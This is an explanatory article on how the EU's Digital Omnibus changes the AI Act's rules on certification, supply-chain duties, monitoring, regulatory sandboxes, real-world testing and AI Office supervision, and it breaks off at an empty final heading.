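
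Where duties remain under both laws, manufacturers can often handle them together. The 2024 text already allowed a provider to include its AI testing, documentation, risk management and quality management in the processes it uses to comply with product law. Article 96(1)(g) now requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this. Under the guidelines, a device maker could keep one risk file instead of two but would still have to cover everything in both laws. A delegated act, by contrast, could remove some of the content the AI Act requires in that file.

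It is too early to tell whether this will satisfy the industries that wanted to leave Section A. Experts at a conference of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. The outcome depends largely on how many duties the Commission finds to be duplicates. If it finds many, the rules for Section A products would come close to what Parliament originally wanted. If it finds few, they would stay roughly as they were in 2024.

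### The risk of fragmented protection

One advantage of a single AI law is that similar systems face similar rules wherever people use them. Suppose a company sells a vision system that detects people, and customers build it into industrial robots, lifts and medical devices. The robot version will come under the Machinery Regulation, while the other two come under the AI Act, possibly with different exemptions. The supplier may have to follow three sets of rules for much the same software, even though the Omnibus was meant to simplify compliance.

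The differences between the machinery rules and the AI Act should be small at first, because the Commission has to keep protection in machinery consistent with the AI Act and manufacturers can use the same standards. The differences could grow later, as the machinery sector gets its own standards. And if Parliament and the Council tighten the AI Act's requirements, the machinery rules will not change until the Commission updates them. To limit these differences, the omnibus requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for joint standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I, but these depend on other standards that are late.

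Each exception also makes the next one easier to request, since other industries can now cite machinery as a precedent. Social Europe warns that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk rules. The adopted text does not go that far. Article 6(1b) keeps AI-supported braking under those rules, however the manufacturer describes its purpose, because a braking failure can injure people.

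## What changes in certification, documentation and monitoring?

The omnibus makes it easier for organisations that already certify products to certify the AI inside them, and it gives providers more freedom in how they monitor a system after sale. It also requires a company whose AI is part of someone else's high-risk system to give more specific help than before, and authorities can fine the company if it refuses.

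Most of these changes matter for products that stayed in Section A of Annex I. One example is software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Medical device law requires a notified body to assess the software before sale, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's requirements will apply to it directly from 2 August 2028.

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certifiers of products apply to certify AI | Separate application, reusing existing documents | Single application where product law provides for it | Same, and one application covers several product laws |
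| Codes for a notified body's expertise | None | New Annex XIV | New Annex XIV |
| AI assessments by bodies approved under product law | Allowed on conditions | Same, with 18 months to apply for designation | Same, with a deadline of 28 January 2028 |
| Procedure for systems under both annexes | No explicit rule | The product law's procedure | The product law's procedure |
| Self-assessment where product law allows it | Only if AI standards or specifications are followed | Same | Same, with confirmation that AI alone does not rule it out |
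| Cybersecurity presumption | For systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme | No change | Also for systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements |
| Help from the original provider | General duty | No change | Duty with three specific items |
| Written agreements with suppliers | Required | No change | Required, with AI models now named |
| Fines for breaching these two duties | Not on the Act's list | No change | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
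| Fundamental rights assessment | Complements the data protection assessment | No change | May refer to it or include parts of it |
| Plan for monitoring after sale | Binding template by 2 February 2026 | Guidance | Guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |

### Who may certify the software

A testing organisation becomes a notified body after a national notifying authority checks its independence and expertise and notifies the Commission and the other governments. An organisation that certifies medical devices needs a further designation under the AI Act, and the 2024 text only let it reuse documents from its medical-device designation.

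Articles 28 and 29 of the AI Act now let an organisation that certifies products file one application and go through one assessment for approval under both the AI Act and the relevant product law. It sends the application to the authority that handles its approval under the product law. The Commission proposed this, and Parliament and the Council added a rule for organisations approved under several product laws. For example, an organisation that certifies both medical devices and lifts has to apply under the AI Act only once, and its designation then covers both.

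The single procedure is available only if the product law provides for it. Otherwise, the organisation still has to apply separately. Recital 17 mentions the two EU laws on medical devices as examples of product laws, but the omnibus does not add the procedure to them.

An organisation must also specify which kinds of AI it wants to assess. It chooses from 22 codes in Annex XIV: eleven for the product laws in Section A, three for biometric systems and eight for types of AI technology. To certify the stroke software, it would presumably need the codes for medical devices (AIP 0111) and for machine learning that processes images and video (AIH 0204). If the company later rebuilt the software on a general-purpose model, it would need a certifier with the code for generative AI (AIH 0301).

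The codes should stop an expert in rule-based software from certifying a neural network, but they are coarse. One technology code covers all images, from brain scans to security footage. It is also unclear which code applies to AI agents. The annex puts "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers, but an agent built on a general-purpose model also fits the code for generative AI. The Commission can revise the list through delegated acts.

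### An interim rule that may end too early

Certifiers (notified bodies) already approved under product law must now apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can assess AI before they are designated. The 2024 text already allowed this, provided that the authority that approved them had also checked certain AI Act requirements, including independence and staff expertise in AI, but set no deadline for seeking designation. In its staff working document, the European Commission said that a transitional rule was needed to reduce the risk of a gap in the supply of notified bodies when the high-risk rules start.

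The rules for AI in medical devices begin about six months after this deadline. Recital 18 describes the certifiers' interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would end before the maker of the stroke software needed a certificate.

Article 43(3) is more lenient, because it sets a deadline for applying but does not end the power on that date. A certifier that applied in time could probably continue while the authority considered its application. The article prevails over the recital, but certifiers would be safer getting their designation before August 2028. The mismatch probably arose because the Commission had proposed a flexible start date, which could have fallen earlier. Parliament and the Council fixed the date but kept the 18 months.

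The Commission gave no figure for the shortage of notified bodies. In its consultations, respondents cited these bodies' capacity as a difficulty, and participants at a September 2025 meeting asked for more of them. If a country designates them late, companies may have to delay a product or pay extra to use a body in another member state.

The Commission's cost estimates imply roughly 13,000 to 33,000 verifications a year. The Commission put the cost of verification at €3,000 to €7,500 for each high-risk application that needs it, and at about €100 million a year in total. The total comes from an estimate of maximum costs made for the original Act, so the real number of verifications may be much lower.

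A company that first sells a version of its device software before August 2028 can keep selling that version without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### What the certifier checks

The notified body checks the stroke software against the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device procedure. Smaller companies can give the body the simplified documentation described earlier. The AI Office will be responsible for the outside assessment of some systems it supervises.

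The omnibus slightly widens the certification check for AI in products. The 2024 text applied only the parts of the Act's certification procedure that deal with technical documentation. The adopted text adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system and later audits of it. Recital 18 describes this as a "technical correction", since providers must have such a system anyway. Providers can combine their quality systems under the AI Act and the law covering the product, so they should face a longer audit rather than a second one.

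If the next version of the software also ranks emergency patients by urgency, it will be high-risk under both annexes, because emergency triage is on the Annex III list. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in most Annex III areas assess their own systems without a notified body. Medical device law requires a notified body. The omnibus gives precedence to the product law's procedure, so the company cannot use the triage function to avoid an outside assessment.

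The rules for Annex III systems begin eight months before those for Annex I systems. The text does not settle which start date applies to a system covered by both, so a company with such a system should plan for the earlier one.

### Can a manufacturer still assess its own product?

Where product law lets a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of having an outside assessment, the manufacturer does not lose that option just because its product contains high-risk AI. Parliament and the Council confirmed this in Article 43(3) because adding high-risk AI might have seemed to remove the option.

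But they kept an important condition from the 2024 text, that the manufacturer must also follow harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until these exist, a toy maker whose product contains high-risk AI cannot rely on toy standards alone and will need a notified body. The toy maker could argue that the new sentence overrides the condition, but the condition is in the same paragraph and would then have no purpose. The delay to the standards therefore matters more than the confirmation. The maker of the stroke software gains nothing either way, because medical device law gives it no such option.

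The joint standards described earlier would let a manufacturer follow one standard instead of reconciling two. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request them "without undue delay", but the joint standards will have to come after the AI standards.

The 2024 text already presumed that a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme met the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The omnibus adds a second presumption in Article 42(3), which repeats an existing rule so that readers of the AI Act can find it. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, already treats a high-risk AI system that meets its requirements as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness, which the provider must still prove separately. The stroke software cannot benefit, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes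 medical devices.

### When one company's AI becomes another's high-risk system

Few companies build every part of an AI system themselves. Suppose the maker of the stroke software started with a program that another company sells for sorting and measuring images in archives. That program was not high-risk until the stroke company gave it a medical purpose.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that version. But the new provider may be unable to pass the conformity assessment without information that only the original provider has.

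The 2024 version of *Article 25* therefore already required the original provider to cooperate closely, provide the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The Commission proposed no change. Parliament and the Council specified that, where relevant, the archive company must:

- hand over enough technical documentation for the stroke company to assess compliance
- tell it about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
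- give it targeted technical access, for example to test and validate the system.

The second item could matter most to patients. If the archive company knows that its program measures poorly on images from older scanners, the stroke company needs to know before a hospital discovers the problem.

The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This opt-out was in the 2024 text too, but more companies now have a reason to use it. Adding a sentence to the licence takes far less work than preparing documentation for customers in regulated industries. If many suppliers do so, the new list will mostly help customers of companies that wanted to cooperate anyway.

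### Agreements with suppliers, and the new fines

Under Article 25(4), when a supplier's product becomes part of a high-risk system, the system's provider and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This duty dates from 2024, but the omnibus adds AI models to the list of supplies it covers, which already included AI systems, tools, services, components and processes.

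Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except when the tool is a general-purpose model. If the stroke company downloads an open general-purpose model, it must therefore reach a written agreement with the developer, who may not know the company exists.

Breaches of both duties now carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for SMEs and SMCs. The 2024 text did not include Article 25 in its list of fines for ordinary breaches, and the European Commission did not propose adding it. The new law was meant to reduce burdens, and its recitals do not explain why it adds these. The likely reason is that a small device maker has little bargaining power over a large AI supplier, which could otherwise refuse to sign a contract.

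The fines may not apply to every supplier, however. The new point in Article 99(4) covers "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It does not include a company that only labels training data or sells a software component. If such a supplier refuses to sign an agreement, an authority could fine the stroke company but perhaps not the supplier.

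This gap is likely to matter because, according to the think-tank report *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026), real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. The stroke software might combine a model from one company, scans labelled by another and cloud services from a third, each with its own suppliers. The Commission has been preparing guidelines on responsibilities along this chain. They could clarify how much information a supplier must provide, but they cannot extend the fines to companies outside the definition.

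Companies have time to negotiate, because Article 25 is among the postponed rules.

### When a hospital uses the software

Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty applies only to Annex III systems. A public hospital would need an assessment for the version of its stroke software that ranks emergency patients, but not for software that only finds strokes.

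The hospital will probably also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because the software processes health data on a large scale. Under the 2024 text, the fundamental rights assessment was supposed to "complement" this overlapping assessment, which left it unclear how much the hospital had to write again. The hospital may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office's template for the latter must also allow this where relevant.

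The hospital saves some work because it can reuse its description of how it handles scans and who has access to them. It must still consider matters that a data protection assessment may not cover in enough detail, such as whether the ranking disadvantages patients with unusual symptoms, who can overrule it, and how a patient can complain. The Commission had proposed no change here.

### Monitoring the software after sale

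The stroke company must also keep collecting and reviewing information about how its software performs. The software might start to miss small strokes after a hospital buys a new scanner, for instance. The company needs a monitoring plan that would reveal such a problem, and the notified body assesses that plan as part of the technical documentation.

The 2024 text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, with a list of what they must include. Businesses objected that monitoring differs greatly between sectors. The Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance, with no deadline. Parliament and the Council accepted this but required the guidance to include a template and set a deadline of 2 September 2027. According to Recital 41, the template is voluntary.

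This seems a sensible compromise. A single form wouldn't suit every provider very well, since a company that monitors medical software has to follow up missed diagnoses, while one that sells a hiring tool has to look for unfair rejections. A small provider without a compliance department can still use the template. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans and notice what is missing. The deadline also leaves providers of Annex III systems only three months to use the guidance before their rules start, though makers of medical devices have eleven.

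A leftover phrase makes it less clear whether device makers must use the monitoring template. *Article 72(4)* lets them build AI monitoring into the plans they already have under product law, if this gives equivalent protection. But it still includes the phrase "using the template", which was binding when Parliament and the Council wrote the paragraph in 2024. Taken literally, this would require companies that combine their plans to use a template that is voluntary for everyone else. This is probably an oversight, and the Commission could say so in its guidance.

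If monitoring shows that the software needs an update, the company must check whether the change is a substantial modification. If it is, the software needs a new conformity assessment. Software that continues to learn after sale does not need one for changes that the company planned in advance and described in its original documentation. The omnibus did not change these rules, so a company that expects to retrain its software on scans from new machines should describe that retraining in its first application.

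## Where can AI systems be tested before they are sold?

A company can test an AI system in a regulatory sandbox supervised by an authority, or on real users outside a sandbox if it meets certain conditions. The omnibus gives governments another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their sandboxes, and allows the AI Office to open one at EU level. The 2024 text allowed testing outside sandboxes only for Annex III systems, and the omnibus extends this to AI in regulated products. For Section B products such as vehicles, each country decides whether to allow such testing.

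A company needs neither route for work in its own laboratory. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before sale from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains. Calling a product a "beta" doesn't exempt it, because even a free release can count as placing it on the market.

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
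|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office | None | Optional, planned from 2028 | Optional, no date |
| Priority access to the EU-level sandbox | None | SMEs | SMEs and SMCs |
| Sandboxes must make cross-border cooperation easier | Where relevant | Always | Where relevant |
| Testing Annex III systems outside sandboxes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
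| Testing AI in Section A products outside sandboxes | Left to other laws | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing AI in Section B products outside sandboxes | Left to other laws | Under voluntary agreements between governments and the Commission | Under national frameworks notified to the Commission |

### How a sandbox works

Sandboxes are voluntary and are not limited to high-risk systems. Under Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a company goes through four stages:

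1. The company applies to the authority that runs the sandbox. The Commission must set common principles for who may take part and how authorities choose.
2. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan for a limited period. If the company also wants to test on real users, the plan now includes the testing plan, so the two sides negotiate one plan instead of two.
3. The company develops, trains and tests the system. Meanwhile, the authority explains what the Act requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If nobody can reduce a significant risk effectively, the authority can suspend the test or remove the company from the sandbox.
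4. The authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons. If the company asks, the authority also confirms in writing what it completed successfully.

A high-risk system with an exit report still needs a conformity assessment, but market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so other companies with the same problem may have to rely on the annual reports that authorities must publish about their sandboxes.

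Authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the system and gave guidance. A company that uses patients' data, for example, could still be fined under the GDPR if the data protection authority was not involved. Participants also remain liable for any damage the experiment causes to others.

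### What changes for sandboxes

Parliament and the Council postponed the deadline for opening national sandboxes, which the Commission had not proposed. The new deadline falls only four months before the high-risk rules start for Annex III systems. If a country opens its sandbox on the last day, a developer of hiring tools there will have little time to use it before those rules start. A government can also meet the deadline by joining an existing sandbox that serves its companies equally well.

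The EU-level sandbox is for systems that the AI Office supervises, which the next section describes. The explanatory part of the European Commission's proposal said that the AI Office would set up the sandbox "as from 2028". But both the proposed article and the adopted one say only that the AI Office "may" set one up, so it could decide never to.

Some companies would then probably have no sandbox to use. In recital 24, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU say that the EU-level sandbox should not overlap with national ones. This suggests that national sandboxes are meant for systems under national supervision. A start-up with a chatbot built on its own language model might therefore be unable to join any national sandbox.

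Data protection authorities must be involved whenever a system in a sandbox processes personal data, and they supervise that part of the work. This duty largely dates from 2024. Parliament and the Council added a requirement that the Commission's detailed rules on sandboxes cover how these authorities take part.

### Which sandboxes are open, and do they work?

Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk systems. In August 2025, it was the only country with a working sandbox, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to and 16 had not announced any plans. It is unclear how many have opened since. In September 2026, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog still described much of the Act's framework for experiments as designed but not yet operational.

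There is no good evidence yet on whether AI sandboxes work. The available studies are about financial technology, for which the UK created the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Marcelin reports that these studies suggest sandboxes reduce legal uncertainty and increase venture investment, but also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. AI sandboxes may be harder to run than financial ones, because one authority might have to handle medical software, hiring tools and chatbots, each of which also comes under other laws.

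Spain's AI agency published compliance guidelines in December 2025, based on its early experience with the sandbox. The guidelines can also help companies outside the sandbox, but they don't show whether the 12 systems in it became safer or reached the market sooner.

The Commission must also adopt an implementing act with common rules for sandboxes. It published a draft in December 2025, and the EDPS (2026) sent formal comments in March. The Commission had not adopted the act by 1 April 2026, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The omnibus added sandbox governance to the topics the act must cover, so the 2025 draft may have needed more work.

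Without common rules, governments have to design their own sandboxes. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that governments had agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles cover admission, liability and procedures for stopping harmful experiments. They could make national sandboxes more alike, but they are only a recommendation. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), Divissenko nevertheless sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

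### Testing outside a sandbox

Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. If the company meets all the conditions, the test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The company can therefore run the test before showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements.

The company must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned and register the test in the EU database. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law does not provide for tacit approval. This protects companies from slow authorities, but an understaffed authority could approve a risky test by doing nothing, which matters more now that the article covers medical devices and lifts.

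The maker of the stroke software in the previous section could use Article 60 to test it in a hospital. The maker would also have to follow any testing rules in medical device law, because Article 60 does not replace them.

Makers of machinery gain less than the Commission had proposed. Because machinery is now in Section B, Article 60 does not cover tests of a high-risk safety system in an industrial robot. The maker will need to test in a country that has chosen to allow such tests under Article 60a.

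### An example: a self-driving shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a self-driving shuttle between a railway station and a hospital for six months. The driving system is high-risk, because its failure could kill someone and vehicles need outside approval before sale. But vehicles are in Section B, so the company cannot use an AI Act sandbox until EU vehicle law includes the Act's high-risk requirements.

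The new Article 60a also lets a government allow such tests if it adopts a framework, alone or with other governments, and notifies the Commission before using it. The article does not require the Commission's approval. In a country without a framework, a company can do only what existing vehicle and traffic law allows.

The Commission had wanted interested governments to sign written testing agreements with it. National frameworks give governments more freedom, but the shuttle company may face different rules in each country. The adopted text has stronger safeguards than the proposal, which would have applied only the parts of Article 60 on the timing of tests, withdrawal and liability. The proposal would therefore have let people withdraw their consent without clearly requiring the company to obtain it first.

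Under the adopted text, the framework must ensure that:

- the company agrees on a testing plan with the responsible authority, so silence does not count as approval
- passengers give informed consent before they take part, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason
- the company protects passengers who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability
- qualified people oversee the test
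- the test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months
- the company reports serious incidents and suspends the test if it cannot immediately reduce the danger
- the company is liable for damage under the usual rules.

Consent must be freely given, and the company must first explain the test's nature, aims and possible inconvenience, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. If the shuttle replaced the only bus to the hospital, patients could hardly refuse. The company should keep an ordinary bus running alongside the shuttle.

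Article 60a leaves out some of the conditions in Article 60. The company does not have to register the test in the EU database, so the public may find it harder to learn about. The system's decisions also do not have to be reversible, a condition that would make little sense for a shuttle's braking, which cannot be undone.

The text is less clear about how the test fits with other rules. The shuttle must comply with EU vehicle law, but that law must not prevent Article 60a from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". The framework will have to specify which vehicle rules can be set aside for the test.

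Under a new sentence in Article 76(1), the authority responsible for vehicles supervises the test, but Article 2(2) does not list Article 76 among the provisions that apply to Section B products. This is probably an oversight, because the new sentence would be pointless if it did not apply. A careful government would still write the supervisory powers into its own framework.

Even if the company extended the test to a full year and the shuttle drove 100 km a day without injuring anyone, the company would not learn whether the shuttle is as safe as a bus with a driver. Under a common statistical rule, if nothing has happened in *n* kilometres, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* per kilometre, at 95% confidence. With *n* = 36,500, the test would rule out only injury rates above about one per 12,000 km, and human drivers injure people far less often than that. The company would still learn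 how the shuttle copes with rain and busy junctions.

### Is it right to test on the public?

Real-world tests expose people to systems that nobody has yet shown to be safe, while the company gets the data and any later profit. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the Act's rules on experiments partly determine "who bears technological uncertainty". *Recital 141* of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for "appropriate and sufficient guarantees" for people affected by tests outside sandboxes, including informed consent.

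The Act requires consent from people who participate in a test. This works well for the shuttle's passengers, but a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of it probably doesn't count as a participant. The pedestrian's safety therefore depends on the testing plan and the people who oversee the test. A government could help by requiring a low speed limit, a safety driver and clear signs on the vehicle.

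Consent can also be weak, for example if an employer tests a hiring tool on applicants who feel unable to refuse.

If real-world tests before sale were banned, companies would have to rely on laboratory results, and the first real-world trial would begin after sale, usually with more people and without their consent. A limited test that an authority can stop seems safer. This argument depends on someone checking the plan, however, and Article 60 allows some tests to start if the authority does not reply in time.

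## Which AI systems does the Commission supervise, and which stay with national authorities?

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly everything else, including most organisations that only use AI. The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers over the first group. The omnibus makes those powers exclusive, extends them to AI in the platforms and search engines, and leaves some sensitive areas to national authorities.

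### How the rule changed

Under the 2024 version of Article 75(1), the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The typical example was a chatbot from a company that had trained its own language model. The AI Office had all the powers of a market surveillance authority over such a system, but the article did not explicitly remove national authorities' powers. According to a recital, supervision should take place at EU level to avoid overlaps, so it was unclear whether a national authority could still open its own case.

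The European Commission proposed giving the AI Office exclusive powers and extending them to AI in the largest platforms and search engines. Parliament and the Council accepted both ideas but changed the scope of those powers.

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built on the provider's own model | AI Office, with the national role unclear | AI Office only | AI Office only |
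| Model and system from different companies in one group | Not addressed | Not addressed | AI Office only |
| Other AI in very large platforms and search engines | National authorities | AI Office only | AI Office only |
| Exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model | None | Annex I products | Annex I products, critical infrastructure, certain public and financial bodies, and justice |
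| Requests for documents by equality and other rights bodies | To the company | Through the market surveillance authority | Through the market surveillance authority |
| Resources of the AI Office | No specific rule | Estimate of 53 posts | Duty to provide adequate resources |

If the rule covered only "the same provider", a corporate group could change its supervisor by training a model in one subsidiary and selling the chatbot built on it through another. The adopted text therefore also covers providers that belong to the same "undertaking", EU competition law's term for a whole economic unit, however many companies it contains.

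Supervision depends on whether the company selling an AI system also made the underlying model, not on the company's size. A 12-person start-up that trains its own language model and sells a writing tool based on it comes under the AI Office, while a multinational that builds a hiring tool on another company's model comes under national authorities, although its tool can do more harm. The division is based on who made the model because the Commission already has exclusive powers over general-purpose models, so one office can examine a model and its maker's products together.

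### The four exceptions

National authorities keep some systems even if one company made both the system and the model. In recital 31, the European Parliament and Council of the EU justify this mainly by the fact that some sectors already have specialised supervisors. The exceptions cover:

- AI related to Annex I products, such as medical devices, lifts, machinery and cars
- AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity (Annex III, point 2)
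- AI that the police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, to the extent that Article 74(6) covers it
- AI used in the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges to research and apply the law (part of Annex III, point 8).

The exception for police, border and financial bodies is narrow because it depends on who provides the system rather than who uses it. Few police forces will train a general-purpose model and build a tool on it. If a model maker sells the police a tool for assessing evidence, the exception does not apply, so the AI Office supervises the model maker and a national authority supervises the police force as the deployer. If the same company sells a research tool to a court, national authorities supervise both the company and the court, and the recitals do not explain why the two cases differ.

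The reference to Article 74(6) also seems badly placed. That paragraph makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI that regulated financial institutions provide or use in direct connection with their services. It doesn't mention the police or border authorities, so if the condition applied to them too, none of their systems could meet it. Parliament and the Council presumably meant the condition to limit only the exception for financial institutions.

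Point 8 of Annex III also covers AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. The exception mentions only the administration of justice, so the AI Office supervises an election tool if its provider also made the model.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, supervises the AI systems that the EU's own institutions use or provide.

### AI in very large platforms and search engines

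The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, has stricter rules for platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 75(1)(b) of the AI Act, the AI Office has exclusive powers over any AI system that is such a service or is integrated into one. The AI Office has these powers regardless of who made the model, and none of the four exceptions applies.

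Some designated services already contained chatbots, such as Grok on the social network X. Grok was already under investigation, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated a chatbot in its own right for the first time, when it classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the stricter DSA duties. The AI Office does not have to wait until then to use its powers under Article 75, because they depend on the designation itself.

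For most purposes, the designation did not change who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. The AI Office was already responsible under the rule on companies' own models, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The designation matters where that rule has exceptions, such as for a ChatGPT function that legally counted as a medical device. National authorities would normally supervise that function, but the AI Office would do so if it were part of a designated search engine.

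It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that the decision refers simply to "ChatGPT", although only some of its features work like a search engine. Many conversations never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and they compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messages. They also suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks under the DSA even without a separate designation.

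The same uncertainty could affect other companies that offer apps inside ChatGPT. If such an app counts as integrated into a designated search engine, the AI Office takes over supervision of its provider from national authorities. A small developer might not notice the change.

### Two laws, one Commission

Karathanasis explains in *AI Act and DSA* that the AI Act ties systemic risk to what a general-purpose model can do, while the DSA assesses it at the level of the platform. The Next Web warns that some harms could be covered by neither law. Its example is a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot, which is not a systemic risk under the AI Act and not clearly a risk of a search engine either. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

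Recital 32 sets out how the Commission should apply the AI Act and the DSA together. For AI in a designated service, it should start with the risk assessment, the measures against those risks and the independent audit that the DSA already requires. The Commission's DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether the AI Act bans a feature. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. If the company has already been fined for the same conduct under another law, the authorities must take that fine into account to keep the total proportionate.

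The recital also requires the company's consent before the Commission can use information obtained under one law as a basis for enforcing the other. A company under investigation has little reason to agree, so the Commission may have to request the same document twice. This weakens the argument that one supervisor for both laws will be more efficient.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface sees the remaining gap as mainly institutional. Böswald regards the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for duties concerning the model. Böswald recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk classification. The limit on sharing would not prevent them from agreeing on categories, since they could do so without exchanging evidence about a particular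 company.

### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five common situations.

| Case | Supervisor under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company made the model and the system |
| A start-up's travel app on a rented model | National authority | Different companies made the model and the app |
| A bank's own credit-scoring tool | National financial supervisor | The bank did not make the model, or the exception for financial institutions applies |
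| A very large video platform's own recommender | AI Office | The system is part of a designated platform |
| A company that uses a model maker's assistant | AI Office for the model maker, national authority for the company | The company is a deployer outside the model maker's group |

The national authority supervises the start-up's app, while the AI Office supervises the model that the start-up rents. If the start-up retrains the model heavily, it can become the provider of a new model, and the AI Office would then supervise the app too. Commission guidelines from 2025 set the threshold for retraining at a third of the computation used to train the original model, which few start-ups will reach. A start-up can also ask its national authority for advice. Article 70(8) does not limit this advice to systems that the authority supervises, but the advice would not bind the AI Office.

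If the bank buys a finished credit tool from a model maker instead of building its own, the AI Office supervises the model maker, and the financial supervisor checks only how the bank uses the tool. Many credit tools do not use a general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise both the makers of those tools and the banks that use them.

The AI Office supervises the platform's recommender even if it is a simple statistical system. But the AI Act requires little of it, because recommending videos is not on the list of high-risk uses. The AI Office would mainly check that the recommender does not break one of the bans, for example by manipulating users. The DSA has more rules on how such systems spread harmful content.

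The result is stranger if the very large platform buys a content moderation tool from a small company. Under the AI Act, the Commission then has exclusive powers over the supplier but not over the platform. The AI Office supervises the supplier because its tool is integrated into the platform. A national authority supervises the platform's use of the tool because the platform is only a deployer and does not belong to the supplier's group.

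National authorities still supervise the company with the assistant for its own duties, such as supporting AI literacy and labelling deepfakes. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes that a business does not take on ChatGPT's status under the DSA merely by using it. But if the company adapts the assistant to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A national authority will supervise it in this role too, because the company did not make the model.

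### An example: a complaint about a hiring tool

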